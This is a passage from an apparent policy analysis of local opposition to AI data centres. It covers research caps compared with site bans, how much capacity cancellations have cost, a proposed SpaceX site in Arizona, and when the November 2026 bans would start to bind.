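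Parrack's version, a cap on research, would limit how fast the best models improve but leave companies free to build data centres and use them to serve customers. A local ban on data centres, by contrast, would reduce the space available for all computing, whether it serves hospitals or trains a dangerous model, and companies could still prioritise research in the data centres they have. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warns that a political backlash against AI's disruptions could lead to broad, poorly reasoned bans on data centres.

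### How much capacity opposition has cost

Local opposition has probably had little effect on total computing capacity so far. Chips and memory were the scarcest inputs in 2026, so a company that lost one site could usually install its chips at another. The effect may have been larger in 2024 and 2025, when companies more often lacked sites with power, but most projects that residents defeated in those years would not have opened until later.

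Developers still seem to expect to get permission. A year after the Tucson vote, SpaceX proposed what would be Arizona's largest data centre, near Willcox, in the next county (Migoya, 2026, *SpaceX proposes massive data center in Southern Arizona*). The $50 billion project faces a hearing on 9 December 2026, and questions about power, water and its effects on the community are still open (Migoya, 2026, *Elon Musk picks a big name for massive AI data center*).

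Delays cost more when chips are easier to get. A gigawatt site with five-year chips has to earn $14 billion a year, so leaving 286 megawatts empty for a year would mean about $4 billion in lost revenue. During a chip shortage, the owner can avoid most of that loss by using the chips elsewhere, but if every suitable site is full, the chips sit in storage.

The cancelled capacity is already large enough to matter in that situation. If the biggest cloud companies spent all of the $1.3 trillion that Nvidia expects for 2027 on complete sites at $60 billion a gigawatt, they would need room for about 22 gigawatts. Heatmap Pro counted 4.7 gigawatts cancelled in 2025, about a fifth of that. The permanent loss is smaller, because some of those projects will have moved and others might never have found a tenant.

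Project Blue will finish its first phase about three and a half years after the county approved the project, if Beale keeps to its schedule. The bans that voters passed in November 2026 will therefore mostly affect capacity for 2029 and later. By then new chip and memory factories should be producing, and local consent could become a binding constraint if large states such as Texas follow the towns in passing bans.
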